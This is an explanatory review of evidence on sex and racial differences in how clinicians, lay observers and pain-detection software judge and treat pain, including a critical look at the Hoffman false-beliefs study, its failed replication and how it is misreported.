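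Younger women and men waited equally long overall, but not in every subgroup. Among those who had already received a painkiller in the ambulance, women waited 59% longer than men for their next one. Women who made their own way to hospital waited less time than men who did. These subgroups are small, and with so many comparisons, some differences will arise by chance.

Women in this study were at least as likely as men to eventually get a painkiller. The table compares the raw treatment rates from the emergency studies.

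| Study | Treatment | Women | Men | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzikevits and colleagues, Israel | Any painkiller prescribed | 38% | 47% | 0.81 |
| Guzikevits and colleagues, United States | Any painkiller prescribed | 26% | 31% | 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues, abdominal pain | Any painkiller | 60% | 67% | 0.90 |
| Chen and colleagues, abdominal pain | Opioid | 45% | 56% | 0.80 |
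| Schmidt and colleagues, air rescue | Any painkiller | 62.0% | 66.9% | 0.93 |
| Schmidt and colleagues, air rescue | Opioid | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.88 |
| Moss and colleagues, fractures | Any painkiller in hospital | 80.5% | 76.5% | 1.05 |

### When a scan settles the matter

The fracture result fits a broader pattern. Bernardes and Samulowitz describe a study of five emergency departments in which women waited longer than men for pain medication if they had abdominal pain, but not if they had a fracture. The racial gap also tends to be smaller for injuries that show up on an X-ray.

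In an experiment on low back pain, female nurses found women's pain less credible than men's, and more often attributed it to psychological causes, when the case included no diagnostic evidence of disease. When the case did include such evidence, they judged women's pain to be more credible and more disabling than men's. Diagnostic evidence therefore seems to have affected their judgment of women much more than their judgment of men. If the nurses had simply assumed that women complain readily, one would expect them to discount women's pain with or without that evidence.

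*International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (2026) reports that, across several studies, clinicians were more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated or psychosomatic, especially if it was acute and had no visible cause. In one study in the review, however, clinicians considered women credible when they reported more pain.

However, the gap sometimes persists even when the injury is visible. In the German data, injured women were less likely than injured men to get a painkiller. Bernardes and Samulowitz also cite an emergency department study in which men were more likely than women to get opioids for traumatic pain, as well as for headache, flank pain and abdominal pain.

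How a woman behaves may also matter. Bernardes and Samulowitz report that clinicians may attribute a woman's pain to her emotions if she shows distress, but may doubt that she is in pain if she doesn't. They propose that clinicians fall back on stereotypes when the evidence is ambiguous or time is short. This theory explains why the gap appears in some cases and not others, but it could also fit almost any pattern after the fact. They acknowledge that no clinical research has directly tested the effect of time pressure.

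### Studies that find no gap

Many studies find no difference in pain treatment between men and women. *Influence of patient sex on pain management practices*, a systematic review of ambulance care, included 13 studies, of which seven found after adjustment that women were less likely to get pain relief and five found that sex had no effect. After surgery, women reported more pain than men in most studies and got less medication in more than half of them, according to IASP's fact sheet *Sex/Gender Biases in Pain Research and Clinical Practice* (2024). But some surgical studies found that men got less medication. The fact sheet also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians underestimated patients' pain most when the patients were mainly men.

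Counting studies for and against is a poor way to settle the question, because many are too small to detect a modest gap. A study would need roughly 6,000 patients of each sex to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the adjusted one in Germany. A study of several hundred patients that finds no difference can rule out a large gap but not one of that size. Publication bias may skew the count in the other direction. Researchers and journals may be more eager to publish studies that find a gap than studies that don't, which would make the gap look more common than it is.

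These results suggest that women receive somewhat less pain treatment than men in emergency care, most clearly for abdominal pain, but not that clinicians undertreat women's pain everywhere.

### The St Andrews review

News reports in autumn 2026 seemed to offer broader support. In September, Euronews' *Women offered less intensive treatment than men for same conditions* (2026) listed "strong painkillers" among the treatments women were less likely to be offered. In October, Sandle's *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* (2026) reported on a review led by the University of St Andrews.

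*Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) is a review of 41 papers published between 2018 and 2023. Fifteen were about heart and circulatory disease, and only one measured pain relief. That paper found that women had lower odds than men of getting opioids before they reached hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.90, almost identical to the German figure.

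Veenhuizen and O'Malley searched all of medicine for terms such as "sexism" and "gender disparities", so their review would have missed many papers that compare painkillers given to men and women without using those words. They caution that the differences they found may reflect patients' choices or appropriate care. The review is evidence that men and women often get different treatment, particularly for heart disease, but it adds only one study on pain.

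### Race and sex together

A Black woman could face a larger gap than the separate figures for Black patients and for women suggest. Suppose doctors give opioids to 40% of white men, 36% of white women and 32% of Black men. If the two disadvantages multiply, about 29% of Black women would get an opioid (40% × 0.9 × 0.8). A rate of 20% would mean that Black women face a further disadvantage, while a rate of 32% would mean that sex makes no difference among Black patients. A study has to report rates for all four groups to distinguish these possibilities.

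Few studies examine race and sex together. Of the 41 papers in the St Andrews review, 29 reported no results for any characteristic besides sex. Veenhuizen and O'Malley tabulate combined results for race and sex from four papers, none of them about pain relief. One gives adjusted odds ratios for a liver transplant of 0.82 for white women and 0.42 for Black women. The difference is large, but without a figure for Black men, it could be a racial gap that is just as large among men. The childbirth study in which Black women got less pain medication than white women has the same limitation, since all the patients were women.

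The largest study to look at both race and gender measured the language in patients' notes rather than their treatment. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, used software to analyse 1.8 million critical care notes from a large American hospital. Physicians wrote more about women's emotions than men's, and less about the pain of Black and Asian patients than that of white patients. Their notes on Black women contained the most language about working through a diagnosis, which Markowitz takes as a sign that physicians found these cases harder to resolve. Doctors who write less about a patient's pain may also treat it less, but the patient may have had less pain to write about.

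The effect of sex on pain treatment may also depend on education, and an average for all women would hide this. Bernardes and Samulowitz cite a study in which clinicians referred women with little education to specialist pain rehabilitation less often than highly educated women, while education made no such difference for men.

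## Is pain harder to see on some faces, for people and for software?

Physicians underestimate chronic pain more often in Black patients than in others. In *When race matters*, Staton, Panda and colleagues (2007) surveyed 463 patients and their physicians at 12 American primary care centres. Each patient rated their own pain from 0 to 10, and the physician rated it on the same scale. Physicians rated the pain at least two points lower than the patient did for 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

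Based on the percentages, physicians were about 40% more likely to underestimate Black patients' pain. Staton and colleagues describe them as "twice as likely" to do so, but that figure is an odds ratio (1.92).

Some of the gap could arise without bias. *White patients are more likely than black patients to receive opioids*, a summary of what appears to be the same survey, gives average self-ratings of 6.7 for Black patients and 5.6 for white patients. A physician who is bad at judging pain and rates everyone at 5 would underestimate every patient who reports a 7 or more, and more of those patients would be Black. To test whether race itself changes what an observer sees, researchers have to control the face the observer is shown.

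### What people expect others to feel

Observers may have expectations about someone's pain before they see any sign of it. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, showed people a photograph of a Black or white person and asked how much 18 events would hurt that person, from a paper cut to a hand slammed in a car door. The 240 white lay participants expected the Black person to feel less pain, by about half a standard deviation. In another experiment, lay participants all saw the same racially ambiguous face and expected less pain when the researchers labelled it "Black", so facial features can't explain that difference.

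The evidence for nurses is weaker. Trawalter and colleagues found a similar gap among 43 nurses and nursing students, but only after excluding others, mostly people who had guessed the hypothesis. *Correction* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2016) confirms that the gap was not statistically significant with everyone included. Excluding people who know a study's purpose is reasonable, but it leaves a small sample. The correction also reduced the sample of Black lay participants to 27, and their lower ratings for Black people could be due to chance.

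### How strong must a grimace be?

*Seeing No Pain* (Mende-Siedlecki, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested how readily people see pain that a face does show, whereas nobody in those photographs was in pain. It used a task from experiments the same laboratory published in 2019. Viewers saw a computer-generated man's face change from neutral to full pain over 11 images. After each image they answered whether the man was in pain, and the task moved to the next face at the first "yes". The viewers were non-Black Americans recruited online, not clinicians.

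In the first experiment, 140 viewers saw pain at an average of 31.2% of full intensity on white faces and 34.5% on Black faces. The two sets of faces differed only in skin tone. The gap is about a third of the distance from one image to the next, so nobody would notice it in a single patient. Viewers also recommended 10.6 grams of pain-relieving cream for white men and 9.8 grams for Black men. The difference in seeing pain statistically accounted for less than a quarter of the difference in cream.

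Viewers recognised anger, happiness and fear about equally readily on Black and white faces, though they saw sadness less readily on Black ones. This suggests that the difficulty of making out muscle movements on darker skin doesn't fully explain the gap in seeing pain, because it should make other expressions harder to see too. In the 2019 experiments, which used white viewers, the gap also shrank when the faces were upside down. Turning a face over leaves its contrast unchanged but disrupts people's habit of taking in a face as a whole. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues suggest that white viewers may rely on this habit less with Black faces.

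The gap does not seem to depend on viewers consciously discounting Black people's pain. Neither viewers' stated stereotypes about strength and status nor their false beliefs about biological differences reliably predicted it. Mende-Siedlecki, Goharzad and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the speed and spontaneity of racial bias in pain perception*, found it even when faces appeared for only 33 milliseconds. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* pools 40 experiments with 6,252 participants and finds that Black viewers also see pain less readily on Black faces, so favouring one's own group does not fully explain the gap. But the experiments come from one laboratory, so a flaw in its method would affect the pooled result too.

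Other researchers have had mixed results. *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* (2023) found no consistent effect of race or gender on pain judgments. Its authors note that they collected some of the data during social unrest in the United States, when the news was full of Black suffering, which may have affected the answers. Kissi, Van Ryckeghem and colleagues (2022), in *Racial disparities in observers' attention to and estimations of others' pain*, found that observers rated severe pain higher on Black faces than on white ones. That finding contradicts a general tendency to see less pain on Black faces, though it could be consistent with a bias that mostly affects faint or ambiguous expressions.

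### Do clinicians see the same thing?

Fewer experiments have tested medically trained people, but some find a similar gap. In *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* (2024), medical students recognised pain later on Black faces than on white ones and rated it as less intense. They were also less likely to say they would offer Black patients treatment.

Practising clinicians may also be worse at telling whether a Black person's pain is real. SPSP's *Medical Providers Less Able to Detect Authentic Pain Among Black People* summarises experiments led by E. Paige Lloyd, in which medical providers distinguished real from faked expressions of pain better on white faces than on Black ones. This is different from underestimating pain. A clinician who can't tell real pain from faked will doubt some people who are suffering and believe some who are pretending, so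 the average rating could be right even if many individual ratings are wrong.

### Women's faces

Zhang, Losin and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Biases in Estimation of Others' Pain*, used real patients rather than computer-generated ones. Lay viewers watched six-second clips of people with chronic shoulder pain moving their arms, and rated the pain from 0 to 100. The patients had rated their own pain during the movement, and trained coders had scored the strength of their expressions.

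The 50 viewers in the first experiment gave women and men almost the same average rating, 34.1 and 33.4. But when Zhang and colleagues compared women with men who reported the same pain and showed it equally strongly, viewers rated the women about 2.2 points lower. Male and female viewers did not differ. A second experiment with 197 online participants found the same bias. The average gap across both experiments was 2.45 points, or about a quarter of a point on the usual 0–10 scale.

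The first experiment used only six women and six men, so one or two unusual patients could have swayed the result. The second used 25 patients from the same archive, which makes that less likely. In the second experiment, beliefs about how willing women and men are to express pain predicted the size of the bias, which may help explain why viewers underrated women's pain. Discounting women's expressions made the estimates of their pain too low here, though it would be sensible if women did show more for the same pain. Viewers also judged that women would benefit relatively more from psychotherapy and men from pain medicine.

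Physicians may not share this bias. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, about 1,200 physicians rated women's pain slightly higher than men's, and female physicians accounted for much of the difference. This doesn't directly contradict Zhang's result, which appeared only after adjusting for how much pain the patients reported and showed.

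*Pain-related stigma as a social determinant of health* describes an experiment with a simpler design that avoids the need for adjustment. Adults watched a film of a child who could have been either a boy or a girl, and they rated the child's pain higher when told the child was a boy.

### Turning a face into a number

The coders who scored the shoulder patients used the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression down into movements of particular muscles, called action units. Prkachin and Solomon combined the units most consistently linked to pain into a single score, the Prkachin–Solomon pain intensity (PSPI):

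$$\text{PSPI} = \text{brow} + \max(\text{cheeks}, \text{eyelids}) + \max(\text{nose}, \text{upper lip}) + \text{closed eyes}$$

A coder gives each movement 0 to 5 points, except for closed eyes, which count as 0 or 1. The formula takes only the larger score from each of the two pairs, because the movements in each pair tend to occur together. Here is how it would score one grimace:

| Action unit | Movement | Coder's score | Points counted |
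|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Brow lowers | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Cheeks rise | 2 | – |
| 7 | Eyelids tighten | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | Nose wrinkles | 1 | – |
| 10 | Upper lip rises | 2 | 2 |
| 43 | Eyes close | 1 | 1 |
| **PSPI** | | | **10 out of 16** |

The PSPI score measures facial expression rather than pain itself. In the clips that Zhang and colleagues used in their first experiment, the correlation between PSPI and the patients' own ratings was only 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. A patient in severe pain who keeps a still face can score 0, and someone who is laughing can score several points because laughing raises the cheeks.

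### The same face with different skin

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, used deepfake software to change a patient's apparent race and age without changing the expression. They started with 100 photographs of Black and white people showing pain and made three altered versions of each, one with a different skin tone, one with a different age and one with both changed. This gave them 400 images, all in greyscale. Lay assessors recruited online, 2,000 on an American platform and 1,200 in China, then scored the action units. The table shows the average PSPI.

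| Assessors | Black versions | White versions | Younger versions | Older versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American platform | 10.83 | 11.93 | 11.19 | 11.57 |
| China | 9.56 | 10.60 | 9.83 | 10.34 |

Both groups of assessors scored the Black versions about one point lower and the older versions somewhat higher than the younger ones. In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, physicians who watched videos of real emergency patients also tended to give younger patients lower scores.

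It is less clear whether the racial gap comes from stereotypes. Liu and colleagues checked that the software had not moved facial landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, but that check could have missed fainter wrinkles. Assessors scored the Black versions lower for brow lowering, eyelid tightening and nose wrinkling, which people recognize partly by fine lines and shadows. They scored the Black versions slightly higher for cheek and upper lip raising. Dark grey skin may therefore have hidden some of the lines, which would affect both Chinese and American assessors. The results with upside-down faces are evidence against contrast as the explanation for the earlier experiments, but those viewers were judging whether someone was in pain, not scoring each muscle.

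In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* (2024), Chinese lay observers rated East Asian people's pain lower than that of other groups, even after adjustment for facial movement, so they weren't simply favouring faces like their own.

### How software learns to score pain

Developers of automated pain detection usually start with videos that people have already scored. The best-known collection is the UNBC-McMaster archive, the source of Zhang's shoulder clips. Coders scored the action units in each frame, and the formula turned those scores into a PSPI, which serves as the training label. A model called a neural network then estimates the PSPI from each image. Training adjusts the many numbers inside the network to bring its estimates closer to the labels, and the developers test the trained model on people who were not in the training videos.

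If the coders score some faces too low, a model trained on their scores will learn to do the same. Liu and colleagues trained a network on their American assessors' scores and compared its estimates for the same face in two skin tones. The estimates differed by 1.29% on their measure. When they labeled both versions with the average of the two human scores, the difference fell to 0.97%. Adding each person's race, age and sex as inputs brought the model's estimates closer to a doctor's scores but raised the difference to 13.4%. These figures come from test sets of only 40 images, and a single doctor supplied the comparison scores. What the training label measures matters at least as much, because a model trained on PSPI scores learns to predict facial expressions rather than what patients report.

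### Who is in the data?

Most research on software that detects pain from faces relies on two public datasets. UNBC-McMaster has 48,398 frames of only 25 people. The BioVid Heat Pain Database shows 90 healthy adults aged 20 to 65 reacting to painful heat. Neither dataset represents older people well, yet people with severe dementia are among those who most need this software, because many cannot describe their pain.

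A University of Regina dataset includes scored videos of 95 older adults, 48 of them with severe dementia. Of the 95, 74 are women, and ethical restrictions keep the recordings private. Researchers combined this dataset with UNBC-McMaster to train PwCT, a leading model for older adults. PwCT compares each face with a neutral image of the same person to avoid scoring wrinkles as a grimace. The researchers found that it performed similarly for men and women, but they couldn't compare its performance by race or age because the Regina data were too limited.

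In *SynPain*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap with portraits of invented people. They used a commercial image generator to make 5,355 pairs, each with one neutral face and one with an expression, for less than $800. About half of the expressions show pain, and the rest show things like talking or laughing. The dataset has roughly equal numbers of men and women and of five racial or ethnic groups, with ages of 20 to 35 or 75 to 93.

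### Whose pain does software miss?

Taati and colleagues first ran the images through FaceReader, a commercial program that detects action units. In some images, the program did not find a face at all:

| Group | No face found, neutral | No face found, in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 3.3% |

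The program therefore failed most often on Black people in pain. Across all expressions, it missed 18.8% of images of Black men and 4.8% of images of Black women. It also missed 6.8% of older faces, compared with 1.2% of younger ones. Failing to detect a face is different from giving it a low pain score, and staff could check on the patient if the software reported the error. But if it skips those frames without an alert, it will record less pain for the people it fails to detect.

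The results for PwCT were different. Taati and colleagues measured how often it gave a random pain image a higher score than a random non-pain image; guessing would give 50%. The figure was 69.7% for Black faces and 69.0% for white faces, so there was little sign of a gap between those two groups. The model did better on women (74.9%) than on men (67.0%), and better on younger faces (72.9%) than on older ones (66.3%). Older East Asian faces had one of the lowest figures, 62.3%.

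This measure can miss the kind of bias that the human experiments found. Suppose a model scored every Black face two points too low. It would still rank Black faces in pain above Black faces not in pain just as accurately, so its figure for Black faces would not change. But a nurse who got alerts only for scores of 6 or higher would get alerts for fewer Black patients. Comparing the same face in two skin tones, as Liu and colleagues did, can detect such a shift.

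The invented faces also have a weakness, because none of them shows a real person in pain. A face was labeled "pain" because Taati and colleagues asked the generator for a face in pain and the result looked right. If the generator draws less convincing grimaces for one group, even a fair model will seem to do worse on that group. There is some sign of this in their results. When they trained a new model on a balanced mix of the images, it still did worse on East Asian faces (68.1%) than on South Asian ones (75.7%). They also found that many of the generated East Asian women looked alike.

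### Can invented faces improve the software?

Training on synthetic faces seems to make software slightly better at detecting pain in real patients. Taati and colleagues added their synthetic older faces to PwCT's training data and tested it on the Regina recordings. Average precision, which is higher when a model finds pain with few false alarms, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. The model's ability to rank pain images above others barely changed overall, and it fell slightly for people with dementia, from 78.7% to 77.8%. *Towards Synthetic Data Generation for Improved Pain Recognition in Videos* (2024) also reports better results on real videos after training with computer-modelled heads.

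Neither result shows that synthetic faces make software fairer by race. Taati and colleagues broke down their results on real patients by whether they had dementia, not by race. Their experiments with synthetic faces suggest that matching the training data to the patients' race isn't enough. A model trained only on Black faces scored 63.1% on Black faces, while one trained only on South Asian faces scored 73.1% on them.

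### Software in care homes

Care homes in Australia and the UK use PainChek, a smartphone app for people who cannot reliably describe their pain. The app looks for pain-related facial movements in a short video, and a carer answers questions about other signs, such as sounds and changes in behaviour. Its developers have tested it against the Abbey Pain Scale, which a human observer fills in. Agreement with that scale is evidence that the app can match an observer, but the observer may also underrate some patients' pain.

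PwCT is at an earlier stage. Researchers have tested it live with 65 older adults without cognitive impairment, who, unlike many of its intended patients, can say how much pain they feel. Taati and colleagues report that an evaluation is under way in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan, Canada. This evaluation should show how well the model works with ordinary lighting, movement and residents with dementia, but four homes may have too few residents from any one minority group to reveal a racial gap.

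## Do false beliefs about race lead clinicians to underrate pain?

Some medical students and junior doctors hold false beliefs about biological differences between races. In a well-known experiment, white trainees who held these beliefs more strongly rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's. But the experiment doesn't show that the beliefs caused the lower ratings, and the trainees as a whole rated the two patients' pain almost identically.

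In the 19th century, American physicians claimed that Black people had less sensitive nerves and could go through surgery with little pain, and slave owners used such claims to justify slavery. In 2016, Hoffman and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested whether medical trainees still held similar beliefs. They focused on beliefs about biology because earlier research had mostly found that racial attitudes did not predict who underrates Black people's pain.

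### Eleven false statements

Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 92 white adults recruited online and 222 white medical trainees, who were either students in their first three years or residents (qualified doctors still in training). Everyone rated 15 statements about Black and white people, 11 of them false, on a six-point scale from "definitely untrue" to "definitely true".

The table shows the percentage of each group that rated each false statement possibly, probably or definitely true. The trainee figures come from *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, a working paper by the same team (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues) that adds 111 non-white trainees.

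| False statement | White laypeople | White trainees | Non-white trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people's skin is thicker | 58% | 34% | 42% |
| Black people age more slowly | 23% | 20% | 29% |
| Black people's blood clots more quickly | 39% | 15% | 22% |
| Black people are better at detecting movement | 18% | 12% | 17% |
| Black people have stronger immune systems | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Black people have a keener sense of smell | 20% | 10% | 13% |
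| Black couples are more fertile | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 20% | 7% | 12% |
| White people have more efficient lungs and airways | 16% | 4% | 6% |
| White people have better hearing | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| White people have larger brains | 12% | 1% | 0% |

About half of the white trainees rated at least one false statement as "possibly true" or stronger, which is the "half" cited in many accounts of the study. On average, the white trainees did so for 11.55% of the false statements, or little more than one of the eleven. The scale had no "don't know" option, so unsure trainees had to choose between "possibly untrue" and "possibly true".

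Only the statement about nerve endings directly concerns the ability to feel pain, and 7% of white trainees endorsed it. The most common false belief, that Black people have thicker skin, might affect how much someone expects a needle to hurt, but it has little to do with the pain of a kidney stone.

The answers also partly measure what students had learned. Hoffman and colleagues counted the other four statements as true, including that white people are less likely to have a stroke, but only 52% of white trainees accepted that one. First- and second-year students endorsed about 15% of the false statements, compared with 5% for third-year students and 7% for residents. Each group was made up of different people, so the drop doesn't prove that training corrected anyone's beliefs. But it suggests that experienced doctors, whom the study did not include, may hold fewer false beliefs.

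### A broken ankle and a kidney stone

Each trainee read two medical cases, one about an ankle fracture and one about a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other white, and Hoffman and colleagues varied which patient had which complaint. The notes stated the patient's race, and names such as Darnell and Connor reinforced it. Trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and wrote down what pain medication they would recommend. Only afterwards did they rate the 15 statements. (Researchers have since tried the same experiment on language models.)

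Hoffman and colleagues counted a recommendation as accurate if it included an opioid and inaccurate if it included only other treatments, such as anti-inflammatory drugs. They had shown the cases to ten experienced physicians, nine of whom chose an opioid for the fracture and eight for the kidney stone, so two of the ten would have been scored as inaccurate on the kidney stone. The CDC's 2022 advice against routine opioids has also made the standard harder to defend. The measure is better understood as willingness to recommend an opioid.

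On average, the patient's race made no difference to the pain ratings. The sociologist David Weakliem (2023), in *Post-publication review*, gives means of 7.622 for the Black patients and 7.626 for the white patients. A gap appeared only when Hoffman and colleagues accounted for trainees' beliefs. The table compares trainees whose belief scores were one standard deviation below and above the average. The middle row is the midpoint of the other two because the model fits a straight line.

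| Belief in the false statements | Average answer, from 1 (definitely untrue) to 6 (definitely true) | Pain rating, Black minus white patient | Opioid recommended, Black minus white patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | +0.48 | +6 points |
| Average | 2.0 | about 0 | about −4 points |
| High | 2.7 | −0.45 | −15 points |

Even the trainees in the "high" row tended to reject the false statements, though without much confidence. An average of 2.7 falls between "probably untrue" (2) and "possibly untrue" (3).

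Trainees who held few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher than the white patient's, a bias of about the same size in the opposite direction. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that these trainees may have known that Black patients tend to report more pain, or may have been trying to compensate for known disparities.

It isn't clear that anyone underrated the Black patient's pain. Trainees with high and low belief scores differed mainly in how they rated the white patient, whose pain the high scorers rated higher. The patients were fictional, so nobody can check which rating was right. Hoffman and colleagues think the high scorers may have felt more sympathy for the white patient, as a member of their own group, rather than less for the Black patient.

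Trainees high in false beliefs were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend an opioid for the Black patient than for the white patient. Low scorers were 6 points more likely to recommend one for the Black patient, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Trainees who rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's tended to be less willing to recommend an opioid for the Black patient (a correlation of 0.46).

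The treatment result depends on the statistical model. In the main analysis, the p-value was 0.018, so a link this strong between belief and the treatment gap would appear about 2% of the time by chance alone. With the two models that statisticians most often use for yes-or-no outcomes, the p-values were 0.061 and 0.054, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The result for pain ratings is more robust, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.012 in the two models that Hoffman and colleagues tried.

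Weakliem thinks there is a good chance that the findings come from random variation combined with "researcher degrees of freedom", the many choices researchers can make while analysing data. Hoffman and colleagues reported several alternative analyses, which limits this worry. But they had not fixed their sample size in advance, and the effects are small enough for such choices to matter.

### Do the beliefs cause the bias?

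The experiment randomly varied the patient's race but not the trainees' beliefs, so it can show only that false beliefs and biased ratings were correlated. Trainees who held more false beliefs may have differed in other ways that affected their ratings. The trainees also rated pain before they judged the statements, so one who had just given the Black patient a lower rating might have found the statements more plausible because they seemed to justify it. A better test would correct the false beliefs of a randomly chosen half of the trainees before they read the cases, then check whether the racial gap in pain ratings was smaller in that half.

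The gap in pain ratings may not depend on the beliefs being false. When Hoffman and colleagues used a score based on all 15 statements, including the true ones, it predicted the gap slightly better than the 11 false statements alone. The two scores should give similar results because they share those 11 statements, but the finding fits the idea that the gap depends on a general readiness to see race as a biological difference.

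The results for non-white trainees also fit poorly with a simple account in which false beliefs cause clinicians to underrate Black patients' pain. Trawalter and colleagues found that these trainees believed the false statements about as much overall as white trainees did, but their beliefs did not predict how they rated or treated the Black patient compared with the white one. The study had only half as many non-white trainees as white ones, so it could have missed a weak link. But when the two groups were compared directly, beliefs predicted bias more strongly among white trainees, and the difference was statistically significant.

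If believing that Black people have thicker skin were enough to lower a pain rating, it should do so no matter who holds the belief. Trawalter and colleagues suggest that non-white trainees either don't apply these beliefs to patients or correct for them. Another possibility is that something else lowers white trainees' ratings and the beliefs only accompany it. In face experiments by Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues, false beliefs did not reliably predict how readily viewers saw pain on Black faces, which supports this second possibility.

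Non-white trainees were also less likely than white trainees to recommend an opioid overall, which Trawalter and colleagues suggest may reflect greater caution about opioids among minorities. If so, some of the "inaccurate" recommendations resulted from a considered judgment about opioids rather than a misjudgment of the patient's pain.

### The failed replication

In the simpler experiment, 92 laypeople rated how much a list of painful events, like the one in Trawalter's 2012 experiments, would hurt them, and then how much the same events would hurt either a Black or a white person. On average, they expected the Black person to feel less pain. The gap appeared among participants high in false beliefs but not among those low in them. The evidence linking false beliefs to the gap was weak (p = 0.040).

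Hoffman and colleagues' result did not replicate when other researchers repeated the experiment. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) reported the attempt in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, which covered 26 experiments published in PNAS. Social scientists had first bet on which results would replicate, and they placed this one among the 12 least likely to. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists the 2024 attempt as a failure in its register.

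The experiment that failed to replicate was the one with laypeople, though the register doesn't specify this. Holzmeister and colleagues considered only experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where Hoffman's team had recruited its lay participants. The supplement to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* also describes a design in which each participant judged either a Black or a white person, whereas every trainee judged both.

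The new sample had 503 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. The size of the new effect can be worked out from the published figures. For this kind of result, Holzmeister and colleagues calculate a standardised effect size, d, from the test statistic t and the number of participants n:

$$d = \frac{4t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

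The original experiment had a t of 2.09, which gives an effect of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.42. The standard error for 503 people is 0.18. Holzmeister and colleagues report a p-value of 0.086 for the difference between the two effects, which corresponds to 1.72 standard errors of that difference:

$$0.87 - 1.72 \times \sqrt{0.42^2 + 0.18^2} \approx 0.09$$

The link between false beliefs and racial bias was about a tenth as strong as in the original study. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.26 to 0.44, includes zero and excludes the original estimate.

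The original and new effects do not differ significantly, so the replication did not fail by one of the criteria that Holzmeister and colleagues report. But this is mostly because the original estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with almost any positive effect. The new estimate deserves more weight because it comes from more than five times as many people.

The failed replication is weaker evidence about medical trainees than about lay people. Holzmeister and colleagues tested one result per paper and warn that the outcome may not apply to a paper's other results. The trainee experiment had a larger sample and stronger statistical evidence, and its participants were judging patients rather than imagining a stranger's accident. But the lay experiment was meant to support the same idea independently, and it no longer provides much support. The finding about trainees now rests largely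 on students from one university and 28 residents. The failure doesn't affect the survey of trainees' beliefs, which doesn't depend on any link with pain ratings.

### How people misreport the study

Many accounts of the study claim more than it found. According to Weakliem, a New York Times article reported that the trainees "insisted that black people felt less pain", although their average ratings were almost equal. In *UVA Study Links Disparities In Pain Management To Racial Bias*, Cornish (2016) told radio listeners that a substantial number of white trainees believe Black people are less sensitive to pain. The Rheumatologist, a professional magazine, reported that most of the white trainees held inaccurate beliefs, but about half had called at least one false statement possibly true.

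Some of the confusion began with the researchers and their university. Hoffman and colleagues write in their abstract that half of the trainees "endorsed these beliefs", which sounds as if half of them accepted the whole list. The abstract also mentions that trainees with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher than the White patient's. But the University of Virginia's press release states only that these trainees "did not show the same bias", and omits that they showed a bias in the opposite direction.

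Academic articles are not much more reliable. Weakliem checked 20 highly cited journal articles that cite the study and judged ten of the citations inaccurate, four partly accurate and four accurate. One of the remaining two described a different study, and the other mentioned this one only in passing. The most common mistakes were to cite it as evidence that clinicians rate Black patients' pain lower on average, or that they prescribe less pain medication to real Black patients.

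These counts rest on Weakliem's judgment alone and may overstate how many citations are accurate. One citation that Weakliem accepts as accurate mentions a belief that Black patients have "longer nerve endings", which was not among the statements. A claim can also be true even if its citation is inaccurate. Hospital records show that Black patients often get fewer opioids, for example, but an experiment with two fictional patients is not evidence of that.

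## Does implicit bias explain the differences?

Implicit bias may explain part of the gap in pain treatment, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. On the Implicit Association Test, the standard measure, most American clinicians associate good words more readily with white faces than with Black faces. But their scores usually don't predict which patients they give stronger drugs. There is somewhat better evidence that implicit bias affects how clinicians talk to patients.

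### From key presses to a score

Psychologists usually measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced in 1998, which times how quickly people sort faces and words. The race version has five stages:

1. Press one key for white faces and another for Black faces.
2. Use the same two keys to sort words such as "joy" and "awful" into good and bad.
3. Sort faces and words together, with one key for white faces and good words and the other for Black faces and bad words.
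4. Practise sorting the faces again with the keys swapped.
5. Sort faces and words together again, now with one key for Black faces and good words and the other for white faces and bad words.

Some people get the two combined stages in the opposite order, because whichever pairing comes first tends to be easier. The test assumes that people sort faster when they already connect the things that share a key. As Hirsh, Hollingshead and colleagues (2015) explain in *The interaction of patient race, provider bias, and clinical ambiguity*, the score is the difference in average speed divided by how much the person's response times vary:

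$$D = \frac{\text{average time in stage 5} - \text{average time in stage 3}}{\text{standard deviation of the times}}$$

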